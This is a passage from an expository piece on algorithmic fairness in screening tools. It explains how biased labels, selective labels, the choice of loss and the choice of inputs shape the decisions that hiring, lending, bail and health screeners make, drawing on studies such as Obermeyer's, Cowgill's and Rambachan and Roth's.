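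Progress in the market has been slower. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers still describe predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public programmes pay only for products whose developers state plainly what the product predicts, and that purchasers test its accuracy on independent data. A buyer can run this test without seeing the inputs or the code. However, the independent data must include a good measure of health, or the test would repeat the original mistake.

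Fierce Healthcare reported that a 2024 federal rule forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including through tools that predict risk and allocate resources. A court has since struck down parts of the rule, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes those parts as extending the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, which is separate from the issue of decision tools.

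### Arrests as a record of crime

Judges care about who will commit a crime, but the available records show whom the police arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a Seattle study in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movement to measure speeding and found that tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

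Their own result is that when the label is faulty, an extra input can worsen predictions of the true outcome. Builders often assume that an extra input can only help, because the trainer will ignore it if it is useless. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so this person has probably committed fewer crimes. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is also less likely to commit a crime in the future, but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the inputs then improves the prediction of arrest but worsens the prediction of crime.

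The condition can be written down. Let a be the best prediction of the label from inputs X, and b the best prediction from X together with an extra input Z. Adding Z changes the average squared error on the outcome of interest, Y*, by

E[Var(b | X)] − 2 E[Cov(b, Y* | X)]

The first term measures how much Z changes the predictions for people who otherwise look alike, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between those changes and the true outcome. If Z moves the predictions in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and adding Z must do harm. Adding Z also does harm if the changes are in the right direction on average but too large for what Z reveals about Y*. When the label is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice holds and more information helps.

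The condition is hard to check for crime because doing so requires knowing Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, with real rearrests but simulated offences. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of offending if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It made predictions worse if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, and arrest records cannot show which is true.

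The health data allow a more direct test, since they include a measure of need. Using a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer's team released, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two screeners to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. The smaller screener found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more black patients, regardless of how many places were available. A builder who has only the wrong label can therefore reduce the damage by withholding the inputs that mainly help to predict the label's error.

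### When the label is a past decision

Some labels record what an earlier decision-maker did. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, using admissions files from earlier years. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had before it. The label was admission, so the program predicted the selectors' choices, and a screener that matched those choices perfectly would have passed any validation test that used them as labels.

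Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual modern example. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had been building software since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to those terms, but could not rule out that they would sort applicants by sex in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

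The Reuters account does not specify the label, so it is unclear whether Amazon's screener learned from biased hiring decisions, as people often say. If the label was whether Amazon hired the applicant, a shortage of women among the résumés would not be enough to produce a penalty. Amazon would also have had to hire women less often than men with similar résumés. If the models were instead trained to find people who resembled past applicants or employees, the shortage alone could have produced the penalty. Deleting the word "women's" changes the inputs but corrects neither fault.

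A model trained on past decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on its own records to predict which candidates would receive an offer after an interview. The model overrode the decisions of experienced human screeners in randomly chosen cases, so some candidates got interviews that the humans would have refused them. The interviewers did not know whether a human or the model had selected each candidate.

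Candidates whom only the model picked were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those whom both the model and the humans picked. They were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers when negotiating pay. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The model also favoured more unconventional people than the human screeners did, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and candidates with no referral or no previous job. These candidates accounted for the gains. Cowgill found no group of candidates for whom human judgement did better.

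The model had been trained to predict something close to passing the interview, so the interview result alone might only show that the model had learned the interviewers' tastes. Productivity on the job is stronger evidence because it was not part of the label. The experiment covers one company and one kind of work.

Cowgill's explanation is that human decisions are noisy as well as biased. In his theoretical model, a recruiter can interview one of two candidates, and the unconventional one is more likely to pass. Write p₁ for that candidate's chance of passing and p₀ for the conventional candidate's. The recruiter gets a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but has a bias worth b towards the conventional one. There is also a random element η, which stands for things like mood, the weather or a sports result. The recruiter picks the unconventional candidate when

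r p₁ + η > r p₀ + b

A sufficiently biased recruiter would pick an unconventional candidate only by accident, because of the inconsistency that η represents. These accidental picks work as a crude experiment, and without them the records would contain no evidence that such candidates do well.

The label in Cowgill's model is 1 for candidates who got an offer and 0 for everyone else, including people nobody interviewed, so it mixes the recruiters' choices with the interview results. If recruiters pick the unconventional candidate in a share q of cases, the average label is q p₁ for unconventional candidates and (1 − q) p₀ for conventional ones, where p₁ and p₀ are their chances of passing the interview. If those chances are 60% and 30% and recruiters pick the unconventional candidate 40% of the time, the averages are 0.24 and 0.18. The trainer would then produce a screener that ranks unconventional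 candidates first, although the recruiters usually picked conventional ones. If recruiters pick the unconventional candidate only 20% of the time, the averages are 0.12 and 0.24, and the screener would choose the conventional candidate every time, while the recruiters did so 80% of the time. The same trainer can therefore correct the recruiters' bias or make it worse, depending on how inconsistent they were.

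The experiment supports this account. The largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had been unlikely to select but had judged inconsistently. Cowgill argues that enough noise can even overcome bias in how people grade the outcome. He expects such models to reduce bias in most cases, but argues that removing it completely would take extreme conditions. At the medical school, where the label was the selectors' decision itself, noise would have helped less. The label could not reflect the later success of an applicant admitted by luck, so the program had no data showing that the selectors were wrong.

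### Experiments with altered labels

It is hard to separate a biased label from other faults in real data, so Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, introduced faults deliberately. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, and divided one of them into groups in two different ways. In some runs they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, for example by recording women with high incomes as having low incomes. In others they removed a share of that group from the training data. They then tested each model on unaltered data.

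The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the two groups (advantaged minus disadvantaged), averaged over ten runs. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies.

| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | No change | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of positives flipped | 80% of positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
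| Adult, income (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Adult, income (unmarried) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Compas, reoffending (African-American) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Crime, local crime rate (non-white) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Folktables, employment (non-white) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| German, credit risk (25 or younger) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
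| NIH, chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions (dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Removing most of the group made little difference in any dataset. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels for women in the Adult data did as much harm as removing every woman, and flipping four-fifths raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.52. On the chest X-rays, flipping a fifth did more harm than removing all the women.

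Ceccon and colleagues suggest that it may be better to leave a group out of training when a fifth of its positive labels are wrong. Leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the reduction was no larger than its standard deviation across runs, so the evidence for this advice is weak. There is stronger evidence that collecting extra data on a group does little good if that group's labels are biased.

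Flipped labels also did more harm where the inputs better predicted group membership. The researchers trained a second model to predict the group from the inputs, then calculated how often it correctly ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was above 0.93 for both versions of Adult, for Crime and for the X-rays, where flipped labels did the most damage, and below 0.70 for Compas and Folktables, where the damage was small. The term E[Δ | x] predicts this pattern, because when the inputs hardly distinguish the groups, the trainer spreads the label's error over everyone, as in the case where all the workers scored 65. Removing the inputs that best predicted the group weakened the effect in both datasets for which the researchers plot it.

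These experiments show the effects of a known amount of label bias, but they do not estimate how much exists in practice. The unaltered test data also retain any faults in the original datasets. The Compas labels, for instance, depend on police and court records.

### Fairness tests inherit the fault

A fairness test can miss a biased label, just as ordinary validation can, because most such tests compare the groups' error rates and count errors against that label. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that predicts performance reviews from résumés and then checks the predictions for fairness on reviews it had set aside. If managers mark some groups down, the screener can reproduce their bias and still pass, because the test measures fairness relative to the reviews.

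Fawkes and colleagues asked how much a test result can be trusted if the label is somewhat wrong. An auditor draws a diagram of how group, outcome, label and prediction are related, and sets a limit on how far the label may depart from the outcome of interest. A computer search then finds the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could take within that limit. If the range is narrow, the result holds despite the doubt about the label. When they applied the method to 14 standard datasets and three kinds of classifier, realistic faults often produced ranges too wide to be informative. They judged that 69% of the datasets used a label that stood in for something else.

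Of the measures, *demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates, was the most robust to bad labels, and *predictive parity*, which requires that selected people succeed at the same rate in each group, was the least. Demographic parity doesn't use the outcome, so a bad label can't distort it, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a biased screener from an accurate one when the groups really differ. In the hospital data, it would have required selecting equal shares of black and white patients, even though black patients were sicker.

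### How much each error counts

The objective includes a loss as well as a label, and the builder's choice of loss can change the ranking even when the label is perfect. Suppose a hospital will give its last place to the patient with the higher predicted cost, and the inputs distinguish two types of patient. Of every five type P patients, four will cost $1,000 next year and one will have an emergency that costs $46,000. Every type Q patient will cost $4,000.

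If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for each type is its average cost, $10,000 for P and $4,000 for Q, so a P patient gets the place. If the loss is the absolute error, the best prediction is the median, $1,000 for P and $4,000 for Q, so a Q patient gets it. Squared error penalizes missing a rare $46,000 cost so heavily that the trainer raises the prediction for everyone who might have one. If one group's costs come more often from emergencies, as black patients' did in the hospital study, the choice of loss could also change how many people from that group get help.

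For yes-or-no outcomes, the question is how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that missing a patient who will have a crisis is w times as bad as giving a place to someone who won't. For a patient whose chance of a crisis is p, the expected harm of refusing is w p and the expected harm of enrolling is 1 − p. The hospital should therefore enrol the patient when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed crisis is four times as bad as the other mistake, the cutoff falls to 20%, and a patient with a 30% risk, who would have been refused at 50%, gets a place. When the screener returns accurate probabilities, the hospital can set w in the decision rule and change it later without retraining. If the trainer instead produces a screener that returns only a yes or a no, w is built into the screener, and a builder who keeps the software's usual setting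 has chosen to treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

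## What happens when past decisions chose who is in the training data?

Even with the right outcome, accurate records and a sensible loss, a trainer can return a misleading screener if the past cases differ from the people the screener will score. They often differ, because an organisation usually learns a person's outcome only after deciding in that person's favour. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and a court learns who offends before trial only among the defendants a judge releases. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, since earlier decisions determine which people have a recorded outcome.

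Let S be 1 for people the earlier decision-maker selected and 0 for everyone else. With squared error and a large sample, the trainer returns E[Y | x, S = 1], the average outcome among selected people with inputs x. The company needs E[Y | x], the average among all applicants with those inputs. The two agree if the earlier decision depended only on x. They can differ if the decision-maker also used unrecorded information that predicts the outcome, such as an impression from an interview. A larger sample does not remove this difference, because the new cases are selected in the same way.

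### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Interview quality, u, is −1, 0 or 1, with a third of each group at each value. A worker's output is 50 + 10u, so both groups average 50. The manager sees u but doesn't record it, so the trainer's only input is group membership. The manager is prejudiced and hires anyone from group A with u of 0 or 1, but only those with u = 1 from group B.

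The company now trains a screener on the output of the people it hired. Half of the hires from group A produce 50 and half produce 60, so the screener gives applicants from A a score of 55. Every hire from group B produces 60, so applicants from B get a score of 60. The screener therefore ranks every applicant from B above every applicant from A, even though the manager had put group B at a disadvantage.

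The builder could have chosen a label that covers every applicant. If the label is whether the manager hired the person, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. If the label is output, with a zero for anyone the manager turned down, A scores (0 + 50 + 60)/3 = 36.7 and B scores (0 + 0 + 60)/3 = 20. With the same manager and applicants as before, both screeners reproduce the manager's prejudice.

The table shows group B's score under different hiring rules. Group A's scores stay at 55, 0.67 and 36.7.

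| Whom the manager hires from B | Label: output, hires only | Label: hired or not | Label: output, zero if not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Those with u of at least 0, as in A | 55 | 0.67 | 36.7 |
| Only those with u = 1 | 60 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Only those with u = −1 | 40 | 0.33 | 13.3 |

In the first three rows, as the manager becomes stricter with group B, group B's score rises under the hires-only label and falls under the other two. In the last row, the manager hires only the weakest candidates from B, perhaps because the capable ones seem like a threat, and B scores below A under all three labels. The manager hires as many people from B as in the row above, so an auditor could not predict from the number of hires which group the screener will favor.

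The reversed screener is also inaccurate. Both groups average 50, so scores of 55 and 60 are too high by 5 and 10, and applicants from A now lose out for no good reason. In the score-gap equation, this error belongs to the training-procedure term, because the labels are right and the best prediction would be 50 for everyone. If the builder fills in the missing outcomes with zeros, the labels become wrong, and the whole gap of 16.7 points moves to the outcome term. The same manager's prejudice can therefore appear in either term, depending on how the builder handles missing outcomes.

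### The theorems on reversal and inheritance

The pattern is much more general than this example, as Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved. Their main case is police searches. An officer sees a pedestrian's recorded characteristics X, such as age and location, and also U, which the records omit, such as how the person was behaving. R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, each search costs c, and a prejudiced officer gets an extra payoff τ from searching an African American. The officer therefore searches when

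E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*. The officer estimates everyone's chance of carrying contraband correctly but sets a lower bar for searching one group.

Suppose a trainer learns to predict contraband from the searches, with X and R as inputs. By the first theorem, as τ rises, the predicted risk for African Americans with any given X falls or stays the same, while the predictions for white people do not change. A low score is favourable here, so more prejudice in the records produces a screener that scores African Americans more favourably. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

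The proof is short. Take African Americans with the same recorded characteristics, and let μ be their average chance of carrying contraband. Let V be the amount by which the unrecorded information raises or lowers one person's chance, so that V averages zero. The officer searches when V ≥ c − τ − μ, and the trainer therefore learns

μ + E[V | V ≥ c − τ − μ]

The second term is the average of all the values of V above a bar. When prejudice lowers the bar, the officer also searches people with lower values of V than those already being searched, so the average cannot rise. In the extreme case, the officer searches every African American, the second term is zero, and the prediction is exactly right for them. The prediction remains too high for white people, whom the officer still searches only when they look suspicious.

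In hiring, prejudice raises the standard that members of the group must meet instead of lowering it. Fewer of them are hired, but those who are hired are better on average, so the screener's predictions for the group rise. The direction of the result is the same whether prejudice adds records to the training data or removes them.

Two further theorems cover the other labels, which are the search itself and "searched and carrying contraband", with a zero for everyone the officer let pass. With either label, scores for African Americans rise or stay the same as τ rises, because the trainer averages over everyone and a lower bar for searching can only turn zeros into ones. This effect is called *bias inheritance*. Some hiring software uses the first kind of label, predicting recruiters' past choices, and some medical applications use the second, filling in missing outcomes with zeros.

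Bias reversal needs three conditions together:

- **Selective labels.** If outcomes were available for everyone, the officer's choices would not affect the sample.
- **Hidden information.** If the trainer saw everything the officer saw, V would always be zero, and the people the officer searched would be a fair guide to others with the same inputs.
- **Taste-based discrimination.** The decision-maker must rank people within each group sensibly and then apply a different bar.

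The last condition can easily fail even when the decision-maker doesn't dislike the group. If the manager in the hiring example cannot judge candidates from B at all and hires a third of them at random, B's hires average 50, and B scores below A's 55. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or noisier judgements about one group, could lead to different conclusions from theirs. But they show that the first theorem still holds under ordinary inconsistency, as long as the noise is unrelated to the outcome and to the hidden information and has a suitably regular distribution.

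The theorem compares a screener with the one that less prejudiced records would have produced. It does not establish that either is fair. It also implies that if a manager lowers the bar to help a group, a screener trained on the resulting records will give that group lower scores. In the top row of the table, the manager hires everyone from B, and B then scores 50 while A scores 55.

All of this assumes that the trainer has group membership as an input. The result still holds without it if the other inputs identify the group perfectly. If they identify it only partly, each group's scores mix the distorted averages of both groups, and prejudice can increase or decrease the score gap. The hiring example has no other inputs, so a group-blind screener gives everyone a score of 56.7, the average output when two people are hired from A for every one from B.

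### A simulation with New York police searches

To test the theorems on real data with an ordinary statistical model, Rambachan and Roth used records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only non-Hispanic white people and African Americans whom officers had searched, so they knew in every case whether the person was carrying contraband. The recorded inputs were age, sex, build, time and place. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, stood in for the hidden information.

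They used half of this sample to build a model that predicted who was carrying contraband, with the stated reason as one of its inputs. In the other half, they undid searches by treating people with low predicted risk as if the officer had let them go. They controlled how prejudiced the simulated officers were by setting different risk thresholds for the two groups. Half of the cases always counted as searched, but the African American share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. They then trained new screeners on each version of the records, leaving out the stated reason.

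As the simulated prejudice increased, the screener that predicted contraband among people who were searched put fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk. The screeners that predicted searches, or searches that found contraband, put more there. The simulation is a good check that the theorems do not depend on unlimited data, but it is not evidence about the actual police, because the researchers added the prejudice in the form their model assumes.

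### Reversal with a biased label

The theorems also assume that every recorded outcome is correct. This would fail in the police case if officers fabricated evidence against African Americans or ignored evidence against white people. In the hiring example, if supervisors rate every worker from B ten points too low, B's score drops from 60 to 50, below A's 55. Selection had raised B five points above A, so any rating bias against B of more than five points puts B below A. An auditor has to know the size of both the selection effect and the rating bias to predict which group such a screener will favour.

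Even when the labels are right, reversal can be expensive for the firm. Suppose a worker must produce 55 to be worth the wage. The screener trained on hires' output gives everyone in group B a score of 60, so the firm hires them all and loses an average of 5 on each. A screener that predicts the manager's decision, with a cutoff of one half, hires nobody from B and loses nothing. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result for a firm choosing among applicants from a disadvantaged group. The reversing screener is more profitable until past prejudice reaches a certain level, where the two earn the same, and the inheriting screener is more profitable above that level. A firm with very prejudiced records could therefore have a financial reason to prefer the screener that passes the prejudice on.

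### Too few cases from one group

Selective labels are a different problem from a shortage of data about minorities, though people often confuse the two. Selective labels can mislead a trainer even when it has a million cases from each group. *Underrepresentation* means that one group supplies few cases, and it can do harm even if those cases are a random sample of the group.

Part of the harm is imprecision. If output varies between workers with a standard deviation of 20, the average of n workers has a standard error of 20/√n. With 900 hires from A and 100 from B, the standard errors are 0.7 and 2. The estimate for B is less precise, though it's as likely to be too high as too low. Adding 800 randomly chosen workers from B would make the two estimates equally precise.

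The other part comes from fitting one function to everybody. Suppose that in group A a referral from a current employee is a good sign, so that referred workers produce 60 and others 50. In group B, whose members have fewer contacts at the company, a referral means nothing, and everyone produces 55. Half of A and a fifth of B have referrals, so both groups average 55. The trainer sees only the referral and predicts the average for people with and without one:

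| Make-up of the training sample | Score with referral | Score without | Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 58.6 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 1.6 |
| Nine from A for each from B | 59.8 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| A only | 60 | 50 | 55 | 52 | 3 |

Group A makes up most of the training data and dominates the fit, so most of group B scores too low because they lack a referral, which matters only in group A. Reducing group B's share of the data from one case in ten to none adds only 0.3 to the gap, because the screener was already close to what A's data alone would produce. Equal numbers from each group do not close the gap either, because the trainer would still need a way to use a referral differently for the two groups, and more data alone does not provide one.

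The removal experiments by Ceccon and colleagues are consistent with this. Even when they left out the whole disadvantaged group, the gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. Both were for women, one in the Adult income data and the other in the chest X-rays.

In the Folktables employment data, where non-white people make up 11% of the sample, neither group's true positive rate changed. On the X-rays, both groups' rates fell slightly, and women's fell more. Women are 46% of that dataset, so excluding them also removed nearly half of the training images.

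These results show that, in standard datasets, patterns in the majority's data often carry over quite well to the minority. But Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, which a prejudiced manager doesn't do, so the results don't show that such a manager's records are harmless.

### Using differences in leniency

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data, a problem statisticians have long had methods for. If selection depended only on recorded characteristics, an analyst can correct for it by weighting. Someone who had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten similar people, nine of whom have no recorded outcome. In the hiring example, weighting doesn't change the average for B. Every applicant from B appears to have had a one-in-three chance of being hired, so each hire gets a weight of 3 and the average is still 60.

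When decision-makers used information that is missing from the records, researchers can sometimes exploit differences in how lenient those decision-makers are. The best-known case is the New York bail simulation mentioned earlier, from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. To estimate the effect on crime, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, the estimates would be too optimistic.

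Their check relies on judges taking turns with cases, so that a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants and the strict judge releases 75. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 85, whose outcomes they know, and have the screener pick the 10 riskiest to jail as well. Using only observed outcomes, they then compare crime among the remaining 75 with crime among the strict judge's 75. If the screener's 75 commit fewer crimes, the screener chose the additional people to jail better than the strict judge did.

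The check can only test a screener that jails more people than the lenient judge, so it cannot show whether it would be safe to release someone whom even lenient judges jail. More recent work supports the view that many judges could do better. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

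Differences in leniency between judges can also help measure how a screener treats the two races. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, asked whether a screener in New York would recommend release equally often for white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They used 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. They counted missing a court date or being arrested again as misconduct, so any bias in arrests remains in the label.

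A judge who released everyone would leave complete records. No such judge exists, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released them all. Using the same method, they estimated that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of black defendants would both be released by the screener and commit misconduct. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives the share of people who would commit misconduct that the screener would release, about 65% for white defendants and 49% for black defendants.

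The gap between people with the same potential for misconduct averaged 7.9 percentage points across all defendants, out of a total gap of 10.4. The screener had no access to race. Other ways of extending the curve gave 8.0 and 8.6 points, so the result doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve.

Arnold and colleagues then repeated the measurement using only released defendants, as an auditor without their method would have to. The result was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels distorted the measurement little in this case, probably in part because New York judges release 73% of defendants, so most outcomes are known. An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty knows the outcomes for a much smaller share of people.

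### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A more direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes by selecting some people the screener is unsure about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this approach with 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers wanted to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, so they had labels only for the applicants recruiters had interviewed.

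They built two screeners from the 2016–17 applications and tried them on those from 2018 to April 2019. The *supervised* screener ranked applicants by predicted chance of being hired, p(x). The *exploring* screener added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = p(x) + 1.96 × b(x)

Here b(x) is larger for applicants whose recorded characteristics are unusual in the training data. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 22% and a b of 0.005, and another has 20% and 0.03, the supervised screener ranks the first higher. The exploring screener scores them at 23% and 26%, so it selects the second for an interview. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the new outcomes and retrained both screeners.

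| | Recruiters | Supervised screener | Exploring screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both screeners picked much stronger candidates than the recruiters did, by the company's own standard. But the supervised screener cut the share of black and Hispanic applicants among those selected by more than half, while the exploring screener more than doubled it. The exploring screener's hiring success was five points lower than the supervised one's, roughly as expected in the short run, since it selected some people about whom it had little data. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring screener, the black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

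The hire rates in the table come from weighting the applicants whom recruiters interviewed, not from a live trial. This method is valid only if recruiters did not use information missing from the records. That is plausible, because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard fields of an online form. Li and colleagues also tested this assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been picking up good signs that the records lacked, the applicants chosen by stricter recruiters should have done better at interview, but they did not.

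The same finding helps explain why the supervised screener showed no sign of favouring the groups that recruiters had passed over. As in the first theorem, it predicted the outcome among selected people only. But the reversal depends on decision-makers having useful information that is missing from the records, and these recruiters seem to have had none. A builder who hopes that past prejudice will correct itself should first find out what the decision-makers knew that the records do not contain.

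The study has other limits. The screeners could add new outcomes only for applicants the recruiters had also interviewed, so they learned more slowly than they would in actual use. The label was the company's own hiring decision, which may be biased. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had job-performance ratings, too few to train on. The available ratings showed no sign that the screeners' choices were worse workers. The bonus shrinks as cases accumulate, so the gain in diversity lasts only if the new candidates do well.

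In that respect, exploration differs from a preference for a group. In the hiring example, a company that tried some applicants from B at random would find that they average 50, and their score would fall from 60. Cowgill's inconsistent recruiters provided this kind of evidence when they sometimes picked unconventional candidates by accident.

### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

Selective labels affect audits as well as training, since an auditor also sees outcomes only for the people who were selected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly a test on accepted people can fail. *Equality of opportunity*, a common fairness standard, requires a bank to accept the same share of each group's creditworthy applicants. Among accepted applicants, that share is 100% in every group by definition, so the measured gap is always zero,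 no matter how many creditworthy people from one group the bank turned away.

An auditor might fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Suppose the auditor wants to compare the groups' true repayment rates. If r is the share of a group that the bank rejected, and ε is the average error of the predictions for those people, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Suppose the predictions are 10 points too optimistic for rejected people in both groups, and the bank rejected 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The measured gap is then wrong by 6 − 2 = 4 points, even though the predictions for rejected people were equally wrong in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues use this to design a lending policy that keeps accepting some uncertain applicants and limits the possible error. In partly simulated settings, the policy did about as well as one with access to every outcome.

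How much an auditor can conclude from the records depends on what determined who was selected into them. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), the best possible group-aware predictor carries over to the whole population if selection depended only on the inputs or only on group membership. If selection depended on the outcome together with either of them, a predictor can look well calibrated for each group in the records but be miscalibrated in different ways for the people it will be used on. The records alone do not show what selection depended on, so the auditor has to make an assumption about it and defend that assumption.

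The alternative is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes and accept a range. If a bank lends to 40% of a group and 80% of those borrowers repay, then 32% of the whole group are known to repay. Whether the other 60% would have repaid is unknown, so the true rate is anywhere from 32% to 92%. Even ranges this wide can settle some comparisons. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between groups. Without any assumption about selection, they give a test for whether a company's present screener could be among the best available trade-offs between the two. If the screener fails, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. Their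 draft of October 2026 does not yet apply the test to real records, so it doesn't show how often an employer that rejects most applicants would have enough data for a clear answer.

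## How do the choice of inputs and the hiding of race or sex change the screen?

Even with a sound label and a fair sample, a company has to decide which facts about each person the trainer may use, and whether race or sex should be among them. Hiding race and sex can make the screener both less accurate and less favourable to the group this is meant to protect, though many people assume that hiding them is the safe choice.

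### Uneven, thin and biased inputs

Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer who believes that college quality predicts performance. The employer collects the *US News* rankings of four-year colleges, where white students are relatively more common. It collects no such data on two-year and for-profit colleges, which black students are more likely than white students to attend. The trainer can then distinguish among four-year graduates but has to treat everyone from a two-year college alike.

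Suppose half of the applicants from each type of college would produce 80 units and half would produce 40, and the rankings perfectly separate the two halves among four-year graduates only. Four-year graduates then score 80 or 40, while two-year graduates all score 60, so both groups average 60. With a cutoff of 70, the company hires half of the four-year graduates and none of the two-year graduates. With a cutoff of 50, it still hires half of the four-year graduates but all of the two-year graduates. Having little information about a group therefore hurts its best members when the job is hard to get and helps its weakest members when the job is easy to get.

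An employer can also know too little about everybody. In another of the article's examples, a firm records which high school applicants attended but not how they did there. Suppose 60% of North High's graduates would be good workers and 40% of South High's, whatever their race. The two races apply in equal numbers, and 80% of white applicants went to North while 80% of black applicants went to South. If the firm hires anyone with better than even odds of being a good worker, it takes all of North's graduates and none of South's, or 80% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants. If it also had grades, and these identified the good workers exactly, it would hire the same number of people but take 56% of white applicants and 44% of black applicants. The average predictions are 56% and 44% either way, so the inputs term in the score-gap equation is zero even though the hiring rates differ.

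Some inputs are biased judgements. Many selective colleges ask for letters from teachers, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers' biases follow race and gender. If the label is college grades, the trainer partly guards against this by giving less weight to letters that predict grades badly. But it can correct for a bias against one group only if its inputs identify which applicants belong to that group.

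### Why deleting race or sex does not remove its influence

With squared error and a large sample, a group-blind trainer gives people with inputs x the score

s(x) = P(A | x) m_A(x) + P(B | x) m_B(x)

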